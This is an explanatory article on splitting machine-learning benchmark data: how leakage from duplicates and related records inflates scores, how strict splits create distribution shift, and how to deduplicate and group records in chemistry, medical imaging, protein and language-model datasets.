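# Splitting data for machine-learning benchmarks: leakage, distribution shift and how to measure them

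## What leakage and distribution shift are, and why avoiding one can cause the other

A machine-learning benchmark is a dataset with a fixed task and a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare models. A split divides the data into one part for fitting the models and another for scoring them. The same model can score very differently on two splits of the same data.

Leakage and distribution shift explain much of the difference. Leakage occurs when information about the test examples reaches training, and it makes the score too high. Distribution shift occurs when the test examples differ in kind from the training examples, and it usually makes the score lower. Splits that prevent leakage often produce distribution shift, so a benchmark's designer has to decide how much of each to accept.

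### What the three sets are for

In supervised learning, each example pairs an input $x$, such as a molecule or a scan, with a label $y$ that the model should predict, such as "toxic". In a benchmark, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, developers may use the training set however they like, and models are ranked by their performance on the test set. Most splits add a validation set. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* (Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina, 2025) explains that the training set is for fitting the model's parameters, the validation set for choosing settings such as the number of layers or the learning rate, and the test set for assessing the finished model on unseen data. However, many publications call the test set the "validation set", as *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella,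 Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) points out.

Researchers use a validation set because a test set becomes less reliable when they use it repeatedly to choose settings. Course notes on the University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting* page give the example of a researcher who trains on 900 items and tests on 100. An existing method gets 68% right and the researcher's own method gets 64%. The researcher keeps changing settings and, after eight experiments, reports 77%. An accuracy near 68% on 100 items has a standard error of almost 5 points, so the best of eight results is partly luck. If the researcher chooses the settings on a validation set instead, the test set needs to be used only once.

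What that single use estimates depends on where the examples come from. Suppose that all examples, past and future, are independent draws from one distribution $p(x,y)$. The quantity of interest is the risk, the expected loss of the model $f$ over that distribution:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Here $\ell$ measures how bad a prediction is. The average loss on $m$ test examples is then an unbiased estimate of $R(f)$, and its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* treats this as the default assumption of machine learning, and a random split is enough where it holds.

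### Data that come in families

Examples in a dataset are often not independent. A chemist who finds a promising molecule makes dozens more that differ from it by one side chain. Related proteins descend from a common ancestor and keep much of its sequence. A hospital scans the same patient several times. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) lists four sources of such dependence in ecology: closeness in time, closeness in space, membership of a group such as a herd, and common descent.

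A random split scatters families across the training and test sets. If each record has an 80% chance of going to training, a test record from a family of three has a relative in training 96% of the time. Many families are much larger. MassSpecGym is a benchmark of 231,104 pairs of a molecule and its mass spectrum, the pattern of fragments recorded when an instrument breaks the molecule apart. Each molecule there has 19 spectra on average, according to *MSAlign* (Krzakala, Melo and colleagues, 2026). For a molecule with 19 spectra, the chance that a test spectrum has no sibling in training is $0.2^{18}$, less than one in a trillion. The test score on such a split therefore measures how well the model handles another spectrum of a molecule it was trained on, and gives little information about its performance on new molecules.

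### Leakage and near-duplicates

Leakage is information about test examples that reaches training and would not be available when the model is used. Apicella and colleagues note that the field has no agreed formal definition. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes it as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data and is absent from the distribution their claims are about. Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields and considered this a lower bound, since most of the reviews they drew on had not checked the papers' code. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports that their running survey had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

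Some leakage has little to do with how the data are split. If a model predicts hypertension from a list that includes blood-pressure drugs, its inputs reveal the answer however carefully the patients are split. Splitting can control the leakage that comes from related records. The simplest case is an exact duplicate, with one copy in the training set and another in the test set. A near-duplicate is a record so similar to another that knowing one nearly gives the answer for the other.

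Sensor datasets often contain many near-duplicates because researchers cut long recordings into overlapping windows. Windows of length $L$ that start $s$ steps apart share $(L-s)/L$ of their readings, which is 99.86% when $L=700$ and $s=1$. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) finds that a random split then puts near-copies of most test windows into the training set. Widening the step from 2 to 100, with all other settings equal, lowered the models' macro precision (precision averaged over the classes, on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.256. Part of that drop comes from having less training data, because a wider step produces fewer windows.

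A nearest-neighbour model shows the mechanism most clearly, because it copies the label of the closest training example. If a test example has a near-duplicate in the training set, the model labels it correctly without having learned anything about the task. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) calls this partial memorisation and predicts it especially for flexible local models and models built from decision trees.

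### Distribution shift and its three forms

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is tested or used on. In-distribution examples come from the training distribution, out-of-distribution examples from a different one. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)=P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by the factor that changes.

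- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, $P(X)$, while the relation $P(Y\mid X)$ stays put. A model learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to classify cartoons.
- Label shift is a change in how common the labels are, $P(Y)$, while examples with a given label look the same as before. A disease spreads, but its symptoms don't change.
- Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ itself, so that the same input now deserves a different label. Psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, and yesterday's patient no longer meets them.

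The cat, disease and diagnosis examples are from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, which also describes a startup with a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used students as its healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, but it would have been useless on real patients. No split of those samples could have exposed the fault, because the dataset contained no healthy older men. The distribution of the deployment data, meaning the examples the model is used on in practice, therefore matters as well as those of the training and test sets.

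Authors disagree about where leakage ends and shift begins. Kapoor and Narayanan count a test set from the wrong distribution as a kind of leakage. Apicella and colleagues call this a biased evaluation instead, because no knowledge passes from test to training. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had (2026) also separate the terms in *Protocol before progress*, a study of models that predict where ships will go. In their usage, leakage lowers the measured error, while testing under shift measures transfer to a new population and usually raises the error. Separating the terms is more practical, since a single split can involve both.

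### Putting a number on likeness

To keep related examples together, one first has to find them with a similarity function, which scores how alike two examples are. Each kind of data has its own similarity function.

For molecules, the prevalent choice is Tanimoto similarity, according to *Analysis and Comparison of Vector Space and Metric Space Representations*. It compares molecular fingerprints. A fingerprint, as *Guiding Similarity Search in Chemical Fragment Spaces with Weighted Fingerprints* explains, is a row of bits, each of which marks the presence or absence of some feature, often a substructure. If molecule A has $a$ bits set to 1, molecule B has $b$, and they share $c$, then

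$$T(A,B)=\frac{c}{a+b-c}$$

The fingerprints A = 11010100 and B = 10010110 each have four bits set and share three of them (the first, fourth and sixth), so their Tanimoto similarity is $T = 3/(4+4-3) = 0.6$. A value of 0 means no common features, and 1 means identical fingerprints.

For proteins, the usual measure is sequence identity. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. To compare two proteins, they align the strings and calculate the share of positions that match. MKTAYIAKQR and MKTGYIARQR match at eight of ten positions, so their identity is 80%.

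Images, texts and spectra have no such obvious parts to count. For these, we can use an encoder, a function (usually a trained neural network) that turns an example into a vector, and compute the distance between vectors. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the cosine is 0.6 and the distance is 0.4. A distance is hard to interpret without knowing which encoder was used. Krzakala and colleagues found that the average distance between candidate molecules for the same spectrum was 0.09 in the space of one encoder, MolDeBERTa, and 0.67 in the space that their own model had learned.

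Once there is a similarity function, every test example $x$ has a nearest-training similarity, the highest similarity between it and any training example:

$$s(x)=\max_{x'\in \text{train}} \mathrm{sim}(x,x')$$

*Refnd* (2026) plots this for peptides, which are short protein chains. After a random split, a large share of the test peptides had a training neighbour well above 50% identity, and many had one at or near 100%. Joeres and colleagues cite an earlier definition of leakage as the average of $s(x)$ over the test set, but find it incomplete because it counts only each test example's closest neighbour and ignores the validation set.

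### How removing neighbours creates a shift

Suppose a designer decides that no test molecule may have a close neighbour in the training set. She picks a threshold, say a Tanimoto similarity of 0.6, and any two molecules more similar than that must go on the same side of the split. If A is close to B and B is close to C, all three must go together, even if A and C have little in common. The molecules therefore form groups, each of which must stay on one side of the split.

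Moving whole groups makes the two sides less alike, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the effect. Take 1,000 molecules, send a fifth of them to the test set, and consider some property on which the members of a group agree, such as the size of the ring system. If groups of equal size go to the two sides at random, the typical gap between the training and test averages, in standard deviations of the property, is about

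$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{G_{\text{train}}}+\frac{1}{G_{\text{test}}}}$$

where $G$ is the number of groups on each side. With 1,000 molecules that are all unrelated the gap is about 0.08. With 100 groups of ten it is 0.25. With ten groups of a hundred it is about 0.8, because the test set now consists of two chemical series and nothing else. A stricter threshold links more molecules, so the groups become fewer and larger and the gap widens. Deleting the offending training examples instead of moving them doesn't help much, since it empties the region around the test set just the same.

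Holding out whole blocks of data can do worse than shift averages. Roberts and colleagues warned in 2017 that it can remove entire ranges or combinations of inputs from training, so the model has to extrapolate where the designer only meant to test interpolation. The standard repair for covariate shift, weighting each training example by how much more common its kind is in the target data, fails here because the training set has no examples of the missing kinds to weight. The distribution of labels can also change. If similar molecules tend to be toxic together, moving whole families between sets changes the share of toxic molecules in each, so Joeres and colleagues insist on balancing the labels across the sets in such cases. This is seldom pure label shift, because the toxic molecules in the test set also come from different families than those in training.

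Ship data show how a split can change the mix of examples. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had divided a stretch of Danish waters at a line of longitude, trained on one side and tested on the other. Fishing boats made up 13.3% of the training side and 35.9% of the test side, while passenger ships made up 34.0% and 5.4%. The split also failed to remove leakage. Across the Danish data and a similar set from the US Gulf Coast, 39–51% of the test vessels also appeared in training, because ships moved between the two sides. Splitting by vessel worked much better, because no test vessel contributed to training and both sides covered the same waters and the same month. The Danish data contain 3,146 vessels with about 17 examples each, and with so many small groups, a split can remove leakage without changing the composition much.

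Krzakala and colleagues find that, for mass spectra, the splits with the least leakage tend to have the most distribution shift, and vice versa. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) draws the same contrast for generative AI, between tests that come from the same distribution as the training data, and so overlap heavily with it, and tests that exclude any example too similar to the training data.

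A lower score on a stricter split may mean that the model had relied on near-copies of test examples in its training data, or that the test set has become harder than anything the model will face in use. Roberts and colleagues observed that blocked splits consistently give larger error estimates than random ones, but that few studies had checked whether the larger estimates were closer to the true error. In their own simulations and case studies, the estimates from blocked splits were closer.

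### The same neighbour can be fair or a leak

Which interpretation is right depends on the deployment data. Joeres and colleagues call it similarity leakage when the test data are more similar to the training data than the deployment data will be. Similarity between training and test sets is therefore not a problem in itself.

Suppose a model predicts solubility, and one test molecule has a similarity of 0.85 to its nearest training molecule. The test is fair for a laboratory that will use the model on new variants in a series it has already measured, where similarities of 0.85 are normal. The same molecule is a leak for a laboratory that will screen a catalogue of unfamiliar compounds, whose similarity to their nearest training molecules is around 0.4. A split that limited every test molecule to a similarity of 0.4 would suit the second laboratory but give the first a far too pessimistic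 estimate of the model's performance.

Kapoor and Narayanan have a similar rule: dependence between training and test samples is leakage unless the scientific claim concerns data with the same dependence. They cite a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but had images of the same patients in both the training and test sets. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had likewise treat vessels shared between the sets as leakage only because they want to predict the movements of ships that are not in the training data. If a ferry company were forecasting the movements of its own fleet, it could include the same vessels in both sets without causing leakage.

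A high test score can hide a weakness even when the model uses only information it would have in deployment. Joeres and colleagues describe how some models that predict whether a mutation damages a protein can score very well when mutations of the same protein fall on both sides of a split. The model learns which proteins have mostly harmful mutations and predicts the majority label for each protein. For a well-studied protein, that majority is also known in actual use, so nothing has leaked by the deployment rule. But the model will misclassify every harmless mutation of a protein whose mutations are mostly harmful, and those may be the ones a doctor is asking about.

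## Removing duplicates and deciding which records must stay together

Whether similar records on both sides of a split cause trouble depends on the deployment data, but copies of test examples are a problem for almost any use of a benchmark. A designer therefore deals with them before choosing a way to split. The work has four steps:

1. Standardise the records, so that copies of the same thing have the same form.
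2. Remove exact copies.
3. Search for near-duplicates and check the matches by hand.
4. Name the group that must stay on one side of the split, such as a patient, a molecule, a protein, a document or a hospital.

### Standardising records and removing exact copies

Chemists often store molecules as SMILES strings, a text notation for atoms and bonds. One molecule can have many SMILES strings: CCO and OCC are both ethanol. Software can rewrite every string in one canonical form, or compute an InChIKey, a 27-character code for the structure. The designer still has to decide what counts as the same molecule. The first 14 characters of an InChIKey show which atoms are bonded, and the rest covers details such as stereochemistry, the arrangement of the atoms in space. Mass spectra often cannot distinguish molecules that differ only in stereochemistry, so matching the full key misses real overlaps.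 *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends matching only the first 14 characters.

Inconsistent formatting can also reveal the answer. In one MassSpecGym task, a model receives a spectrum and must pick the correct molecule from a list of candidates. The correct molecules kept the notation of their source databases, while all the incorrect ones were in canonical form. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on the notation alone. It ranked the correct molecule first 99.66% of the time, but only 8.20% of the time once every candidate had the same format.

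Exact copies are easy to find with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. Identical files always give the same code, and different files almost never do. The choice of what to hash affects which copies are found. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three collections of human-rated image captions, which researchers use to train and test automatic measures of caption quality. File names differed between the collections, so they hashed the decoded pixels instead. The training set of one collection, Spica, contained 68.4% of the test set of another, Polaris, nearly always with the same ratings. Within each collection the overlap was 2.2% or less, so checking each one separately would have revealed very little.

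The size of an overlap also depends on what is counted. Polaris stores each rating as a separate entry, and the shared captions are those with many ratings. The overlap is 68.4% of ratings but only 32% of distinct image-caption pairs. The first figure is more relevant because the benchmark's score is calculated over ratings.

### Finding near-duplicates

One changed pixel or comma gives a different hash, so finding near-duplicates requires another method. For text, the usual method is to search for shared n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. *Tmax* (2026), a study of AI agents that work in a command line, describes a typical check that slides a 13-token window along each training task and flags the task if any window also occurs in a benchmark task. Longer windows produce fewer chance matches but miss more edited copies. With a 13-token window, changing one token in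 every 13 is enough to hide a copy.

Large collections have too many pairs to compare one by one. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of 298,102 Polish documents from before 1918, which form about 44 billion pairs. MinHash avoids most of these comparisons. It treats each document as a set of n-grams and estimates the Jaccard similarity $J$ of two sets. This is the same as Tanimoto similarity, with n-grams in place of fingerprint bits.

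Put all possible n-grams in a random order and note which one comes first in each document. Two documents have the same first n-gram with probability $J$. MinHash repeats this for, say, 64 random orders and keeps the 64 results as the document's signature. A program then cuts each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ values, and proposes a pair only if the two documents agree on at least one whole band. The chance of that is

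$$P=1-(1-J^r)^b$$

*Wieszcz-XIX* uses 5-word n-grams, 8 bands of 8 values and a threshold of $J=0.8$. A pair at the threshold has a 77% chance of detection, and a pair at 0.9 has a 99% chance. At 0.5 the chance is 3%, so the program wastes little time on unrelated documents. The method misses two kinds of overlap. A clean transcription of a book and a machine-read scan of an older edition share few word sequences because the spelling differs. A short text inside a long one has a low Jaccard similarity to it because the long text contains many other n-grams. A separate check for containment sent 180 of 2,944 sampled documents back to the training side because at least half of their content was already there.

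For images, an encoder can find copies that differ in colour, cropping or compression. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) used this method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular sets of tiny photographs with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images each. They trained a small network on the training images, used it to turn every image into a vector, and found the nearest training image to each test image. A person then sorted the pairs, closest first, into exact copies, near-duplicates (the same photograph with different processing), very similar images and different images, stopping after 20 pairs in a row that showed different images. In CIFAR-10, 286 test images had a duplicate in the training set, and in CIFAR-100, 891 did. Including duplicates within the test sets, the totals were 3.3% and 10% of the test images.

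Barz and Denzler checked by hand because a distance threshold alone would have produced many false matches. The same problem arises with the collection of about 80 million web images that both CIFAR sets come from, which researchers also use as extra training data. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) reports that another group's definition of a near-duplicate would count nearly 14 million of those images as duplicates of the 10,000 test images. After looking at the matches, the paper's authors set stricter limits and removed 24,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 60,000 for CIFAR-100.

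With plenty of training data, it makes sense to remove too much rather than too little, because a false match removes a usable training example, while a missed one leaves the answer to a test question in the training set. Zhang and colleagues had enough data to do this, so they added a looser rule that accepted as matches images with a cosine similarity above 0.97 and captions that differed by a few characters. The large overlaps grew by less than one percentage point, and the number of samples to remove from the Spica training set rose from 42,493 to 45,371. False matches do more harm when the designer uses them to form groups, because one wrong link can join two large, unrelated families.

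### How much duplicates change the scores

On CIFAR-100, ResNet-110, a standard image network, misclassified 26.1% of the whole test set but only 2.9% of the test images that had duplicates in the training set. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images from the same source and retested six networks. Error rates rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The ranking changed only on CIFAR-10, where two networks swapped places. This is reassuring about the published rankings, but all six networks were large enough to memorise the whole training set. A smaller model that couldn't do so, but generalised equally well, would have scored worse on the original test set.

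Zhang and colleagues found such a difference between models. They trained caption measures with and without the duplicates. A lower score after removal could simply reflect having less training data, so they compared the loss on two parts of the same test set. If $\Delta$ is the gain from training on the full set, the effect of the duplicates is

$$I=\Delta_{\text{duplicated}}-\Delta_{\text{unseen image}}$$

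The gain on one measure, Pearl, appeared only on the duplicated samples and grew with every pass through the training data, while the gain on another, DENEB, stayed below one point. Duplicates therefore favour models that memorise more, and they have a larger effect when the training set repeats them often.

Duplicates are also common in text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that over 4% of the validation set in standard language-modelling datasets overlapped with the training set. One 61-word sentence occurred more than 60,000 times in C4, a large collection of web text. Models trained without the duplicates reached the same or better accuracy in fewer training steps.

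The share is much higher in RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report that 35.2% of its test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The validation set has nearly the same rate, so the copies came with the archive and a new random split would not help. The leak is also hard to notice from the scores. After Larson and Leach fixed the duplicates, wrong labels and other defects, the 13 models they retrained were 0.9 to 2.9 points *more* accurate, presumably because about 10.5% of the original labels were wrong.

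### Naming the group

Two scans of one patient can look so different that a search for near-duplicates will not reliably link them, even though they share the patient's anatomy. *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* notes that software can find copied images from their pixels, but needs patient, examination or slice identifiers to find images of the same patient or neighbouring slices of one scan.

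Choosing the wrong group can greatly inflate measured accuracy. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, cites an experiment by Yagis and colleagues on brain scans, each made up of many two-dimensional slices. Accuracy was 94% when they split the data by slice and 66% when they split it by person. With the split by slice, a model could recognise a person's brain, or the noise of a particular scanner, and recall the diagnosis. The error is common. Apicella and colleagues mention an earlier review of 32 papers on Alzheimer's imaging in which more than half may have had leakage. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental X-ray studies, found that only 4 of 16 publications confirmed splitting by patient. Ignoring the groups also makes error bars too narrow.

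A widely used malaria dataset has 27,558 cell images from about 200 patient slides. Splitting it by slide would be easy because every filename contains the slide's identifier, but researchers usually split it by cell, according to *MalariaNet*. Other datasets lack the information needed for a correct split. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* uses 1,224 public images from 230 patients, and the archive does not record which image belongs to which patient. Anyone who publishes a dataset should include group identifiers, anonymised if necessary, because users cannot reconstruct them later.

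Groups are often nested: cells belong to slides, slides to patients and patients to hospitals. The right level for the split depends on the claim being tested. A hospital that will use a model on its own new patients needs a split by patient, while a company that will sell the model to other hospitals needs a split by hospital. Less obvious groups can matter too. The pages in RVL-CDIP carry identification codes from the lawsuits, and Larson and Leach sorted pages into the 16 document types with 69.2% accuracy using only the codes, against about 6% by chance. Pages with similar codes tend to be of the same type, probably because someone filed them together, and splitting by document does not remove this correlation.

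Protein data also need grouping. Some mutation predictors give each mutation the most common label among the known mutations of the same protein. If nine in ten mutations of each protein share a label, this method is 90% accurate without using any information about the mutation itself. Keeping all mutations of a protein in the same split removes this shortcut, because the training data then contain no labels for the test proteins. It also reveals a practical weakness, which is that such models do poorly on proteins with few known mutations, according to Joeres and colleagues.

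Keeping all records of the same protein together can still be insufficient. Many deep-learning models that predict from sequences whether two proteins interact perform very well on random splits. Joeres and colleagues report that the models' performance often falls close to random guessing on pairs of proteins that are only distantly related to those in training. Researchers want to use these models on poorly studied proteins, so whole families of related proteins have to stay together in the split.

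### When each example is a pair

Protein interactions raise another difficulty, because each example contains two things that could belong to a group. The same is true of drug-target data, in which each example gives the strength of binding between a drug and a protein. A designer can hold out drugs, proteins or both. Suppose the dataset has a measurement for every combination, and the designer holds out 20% on each side that is split:

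| Split | Drug in a test pair | Protein in a test pair | Training | Test | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs at random | familiar | familiar | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| By drug | new | familiar | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| By protein | familiar | new | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| By drug and protein | new | new | 64% | 4% | 32% |

If the designer splits only by drug, a model can still rely on what it has learned about each protein, for example that a particular protein binds almost every drug. Splitting by both drug and protein prevents this, but a pair with a training drug and a test protein then belongs in neither set, so the designer has to discard it. The amount of data lost varies because real datasets lack most drug-protein combinations.

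Joeres and colleagues tested different ways of splitting data on 15,477 drugs and 12,718 proteins. All their models did substantially worse when both the drugs and the proteins in the test set were unlike those in training. But a laboratory that screens new molecules against one well-studied protein should split only by drug, because the protein will always be familiar.

A search for whole duplicates can also miss overlap when examples have several parts. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) examines a dataset in which each example has two sentences and a condition for comparing them, such as "the number of people". Only 0.042% of the test examples appeared whole in the training set, but 27.08% of the test sentences and 40.75% of the test conditions appeared there.

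### Overlap through pretraining

Many models include parts pretrained on other data, and a clean split does not protect the test set if that data included it. Liu and colleagues examined 26 papers that reported results on the MassSpecGym benchmark in its first year and found evaluation problems in at least 18, including leakage, shortcuts such as the notation of molecules, and programming errors. Much of the leakage came from outside the benchmark, whose own split is strict. Any two molecules in different sets must have at least 10 bonds outside their largest common part.

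Test data can leak into training through synthetic data. Measured spectra are scarce, so developers train a simulator to predict spectra from molecules and use its output as extra training data. Liu and colleagues did this with a list of about 4 million molecules. When the list contained no test molecules and the simulator had not been trained on validation or test spectra, their model ranked the correct molecule first for 40.31% of the test spectra. Adding the test molecules to the list raised this to 43.16%. Training the simulator on the validation and test spectra, without adding the test molecules to the list, raised it to 43.42%, and doing both raised it to 47.01%. The benchmark's own training and test sets were the same in all four cases.

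Pretraining on molecules without spectra had a smaller effect. Some systems predict a fingerprint from a spectrum, then use a pretrained decoder to turn the fingerprint into a molecule. Developers usually remove only the exact test molecules from the decoder's training data. Liu and colleagues also replaced molecules with a Tanimoto similarity of 0.6 or more to a test molecule, which made up less than 1% of a set of 2.5 million. The share of correct first guesses fell from 7.95% to 6.04%. With 50 million molecules, it fell from 9.50% to 8.87%. Some of this may be noise, since a decoder trained on half of the test molecules scored 7.16%, lower than the 7.95% for the decoder trained on none of them.

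Another result in the study is harder to interpret. A system built on a popular pretrained encoder guessed 31.75% of molecules correctly, but only 3.29% with a newly trained, clean encoder. The drop is consistent with leakage, but Liu and colleagues could not reproduce the old encoder from its documentation. A programming error also contributed to the higher score, since the old encoder scored only 10.73% when it processed spectra one at a time instead of in batches.

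Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, and simple filters don't solve it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are differently worded items that teach a model how to solve a test question. They used an encoder to find candidates and a language model to judge them. They found duplicates for all problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the programming-contest problems in CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. MinHash combined with 13-grams removed less than 0.1%. *INFUSER* (2026) points out that this method ignores paraphrases by design.

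The 76% should be treated with caution because the judge looked at 100 candidates per problem. With that many, a false-match rate of 1.4% would be enough to produce the figure. A hand check found a rate of at most 5.5%, which doesn't rule this out, although a stronger model then rechecked the matches. Better evidence is that 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their single closest match. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest candidates were duplicates, far more than such errors could explain.

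To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 examples, with or without 500 reworded versions of questions from MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. The reworded versions covered only half of the puzzles, but models trained with them still scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained without them. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without them got worse during training.

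This result casts doubt on a common check for contamination, which is to remove the duplicated test items and see whether the score changes. With this check, *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) found that near-duplicates barely affected the score of an image model pretrained on a very large collection, and *IronLLM* (2026) found only small differences on most benchmarks for a small language model. Both results show that the models gained little from memorising particular items, but they cannot rule out a gain that spreads to the rest of the benchmark, because it would raise the score on the remaining items too.

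*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with 2,048 artificial programming tasks, each of which depended on a fact that a model could learn only in training. Singh trained one copy of each model on half of the facts and another copy on the other half. Accuracy was 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher on tasks whose facts the copy had seen, and rewording the tasks did not remove the gain. The effect was modest, considering that each record occurred 32 times in training and that guessing gave 25% accuracy.

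If the pretraining data are available, the designer can treat them as part of the training set and remove close relatives of the test examples from both. For claims about new kinds of molecules, Liu and colleagues suggest excluding any molecule with a Tanimoto similarity of 0.7 or more to a test molecule. If the pretraining data are secret, the designer can't filter them, and Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also testing the model on a second benchmark from the same field. If the model's score rises on only one of the two, it has probably learned that benchmark rather than the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

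## Splitting at random, by scaffold, by domain or by date

The simplest splits use a label that each record already has, such as a hospital or a date, or one that a program can compute from the record alone, such as a molecule's scaffold. These splits take little work because they don't require comparing records with each other. Without that comparison, however, two very similar records with different labels can end up on opposite sides of the split.

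| Split | What stays on one side | What can still fall on both sides | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | Copies and relatives of every kind | More data of the same kind from the same sources |
| Identity | All records of one molecule | Its close variants | New molecules similar to known ones |
| Formula | All molecules made of the same atoms | Variants with one atom more or less | Identifying molecules from spectra |
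| Scaffold | All molecules with the same rings and links | Rings that differ by one atom | New chemical series |
| Domain | All data from one hospital, camera or region | People or objects that move between domains | New sites |
| Date | All data from before or after a cut-off | New variants of old examples | Future data |

### Random and stratified splits

Random splitting shuffles the records and puts a fixed share in the training set, usually 70–80% according to Practical Cheminformatics' *Some Thoughts on Splitting Chemical Datasets* (2024). Stratified splitting does the same within each label, so the training and test sets have the same mix of labels. This matters most for rare labels. If 10 of 1,000 molecules are toxic, a random test set of 200 has about an 11% chance of containing none of them, while a stratified one always contains two.

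Stratifying doesn't stop related records from ending up in both the training and test sets. For repeated records, Chemprop's *Data splitting* describes an option that sets repeats of a molecule aside, splits the rest at random and then puts each repeat in the same set as its original. Random splits also favour well-explored kinds of molecule. As scikit-fingerprints' *Dataset splits* explains, random picks come mostly from the crowded regions of a dataset, so the score gives little weight to sparse regions, which can matter more to a company looking for something it can patent.

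A random split is a good choice when the deployment data will resemble the training data. Some drug-discovery projects need a model that responds correctly to small changes in the molecules it was trained on, and for that purpose Valence Labs' *Better benchmarks for ML drug discovery* accepts test sets that contain close relatives of the training molecules. It objects to choosing a model on such a test set and then applying it to molecules unlike those in the training data.

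Language researchers have disagreed about whether to use random splits. In 2019 Gorman and Bedrick found that some published rankings of part-of-speech taggers, which label words as nouns, verbs and so on, did not hold when they replaced the field's standard split with random ones. They recommended using many random splits instead. Søgaard, Ebert, Bastings and Filippova disagreed in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2021). They compared models' error on random splits with their error on newly collected text from the same domain. Random splits underestimated the error on new text, and even splits designed to make the training and test text as different as possible often did too.

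This weakens the case for random splits, because a random split should represent new text from the same domain. But it doesn't show that a harder split would give the right answer. New samples can differ from old ones in ways that no split of the old data can reproduce, for example because different people labelled them. Søgaard and colleagues therefore preferred several independently collected test sets, and recommended several deliberately biased splits when such test sets can't be collected.

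### Identity and molecular formula

An identity split keeps all records of a molecule in the same subset, usually by matching the first 14 characters of their InChIKeys. This solves the problem of repeated spectra in MassSpecGym, but the training set can still contain molecules nearly identical to those in the test set.

A formula split keeps all molecules with the same molecular formula together. It is always at least as strict as an identity split, because each structure has only one formula. But it doesn't always group the most similar molecules. Ethanol and dimethyl ether are both C₂H₆O, so they must stay together, although ethanol is a liquid at room temperature and dimethyl ether is a gas. Ethanol and propanol are much more alike, but they can be separated because propanol has one more carbon and two more hydrogens.

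Krzakala and colleagues still recommend formula splits for identifying molecules from their spectra, because they expect molecules encountered in practice to share some features with those in training. They consider the scaffold split and the benchmark's own, even stricter split better suited to work on truly new molecules. Neither the formula split nor the scaffold split is stricter than the other, since each separates molecules that the other keeps together. Toluene and ethylbenzene share a scaffold but have different formulas, while cyclohexane and 1-hexene share a formula but only cyclohexane has a ring.

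### How a scaffold split works

Bemis and Murcko introduced the usual definition of a scaffold in 1996. The split has three steps:

1. Reduce each molecule to its scaffold. A program removes every atom that is attached to only one other atom, and repeats this until none are left. The rings and the links between them remain.
2. Put all molecules with the same scaffold in one group.
3. Assign whole groups to the training, validation and test sets until each set is full.

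A scaffold split puts aspirin, paracetamol and ibuprofen in the same group because all three reduce to a single benzene ring. This kind of split suits a project that is about to start on a new chemical series. It also roughly imitates moving a model between companies, whose datasets often cover very different areas of chemistry, as Blopig's *Out-of-distribution generalisation and scaffold splitting in molecular property prediction* points out.

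The order of the groups in the third step strongly affects the test set. A common convention, which the software library DeepChem popularised, sorts the groups by size and fills the training set with the largest first, so the rarest scaffolds go to the test set. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used this convention on molecules with 18,650 different scaffolds, and each of the 3,206 test molecules had a scaffold that no other molecule shared.

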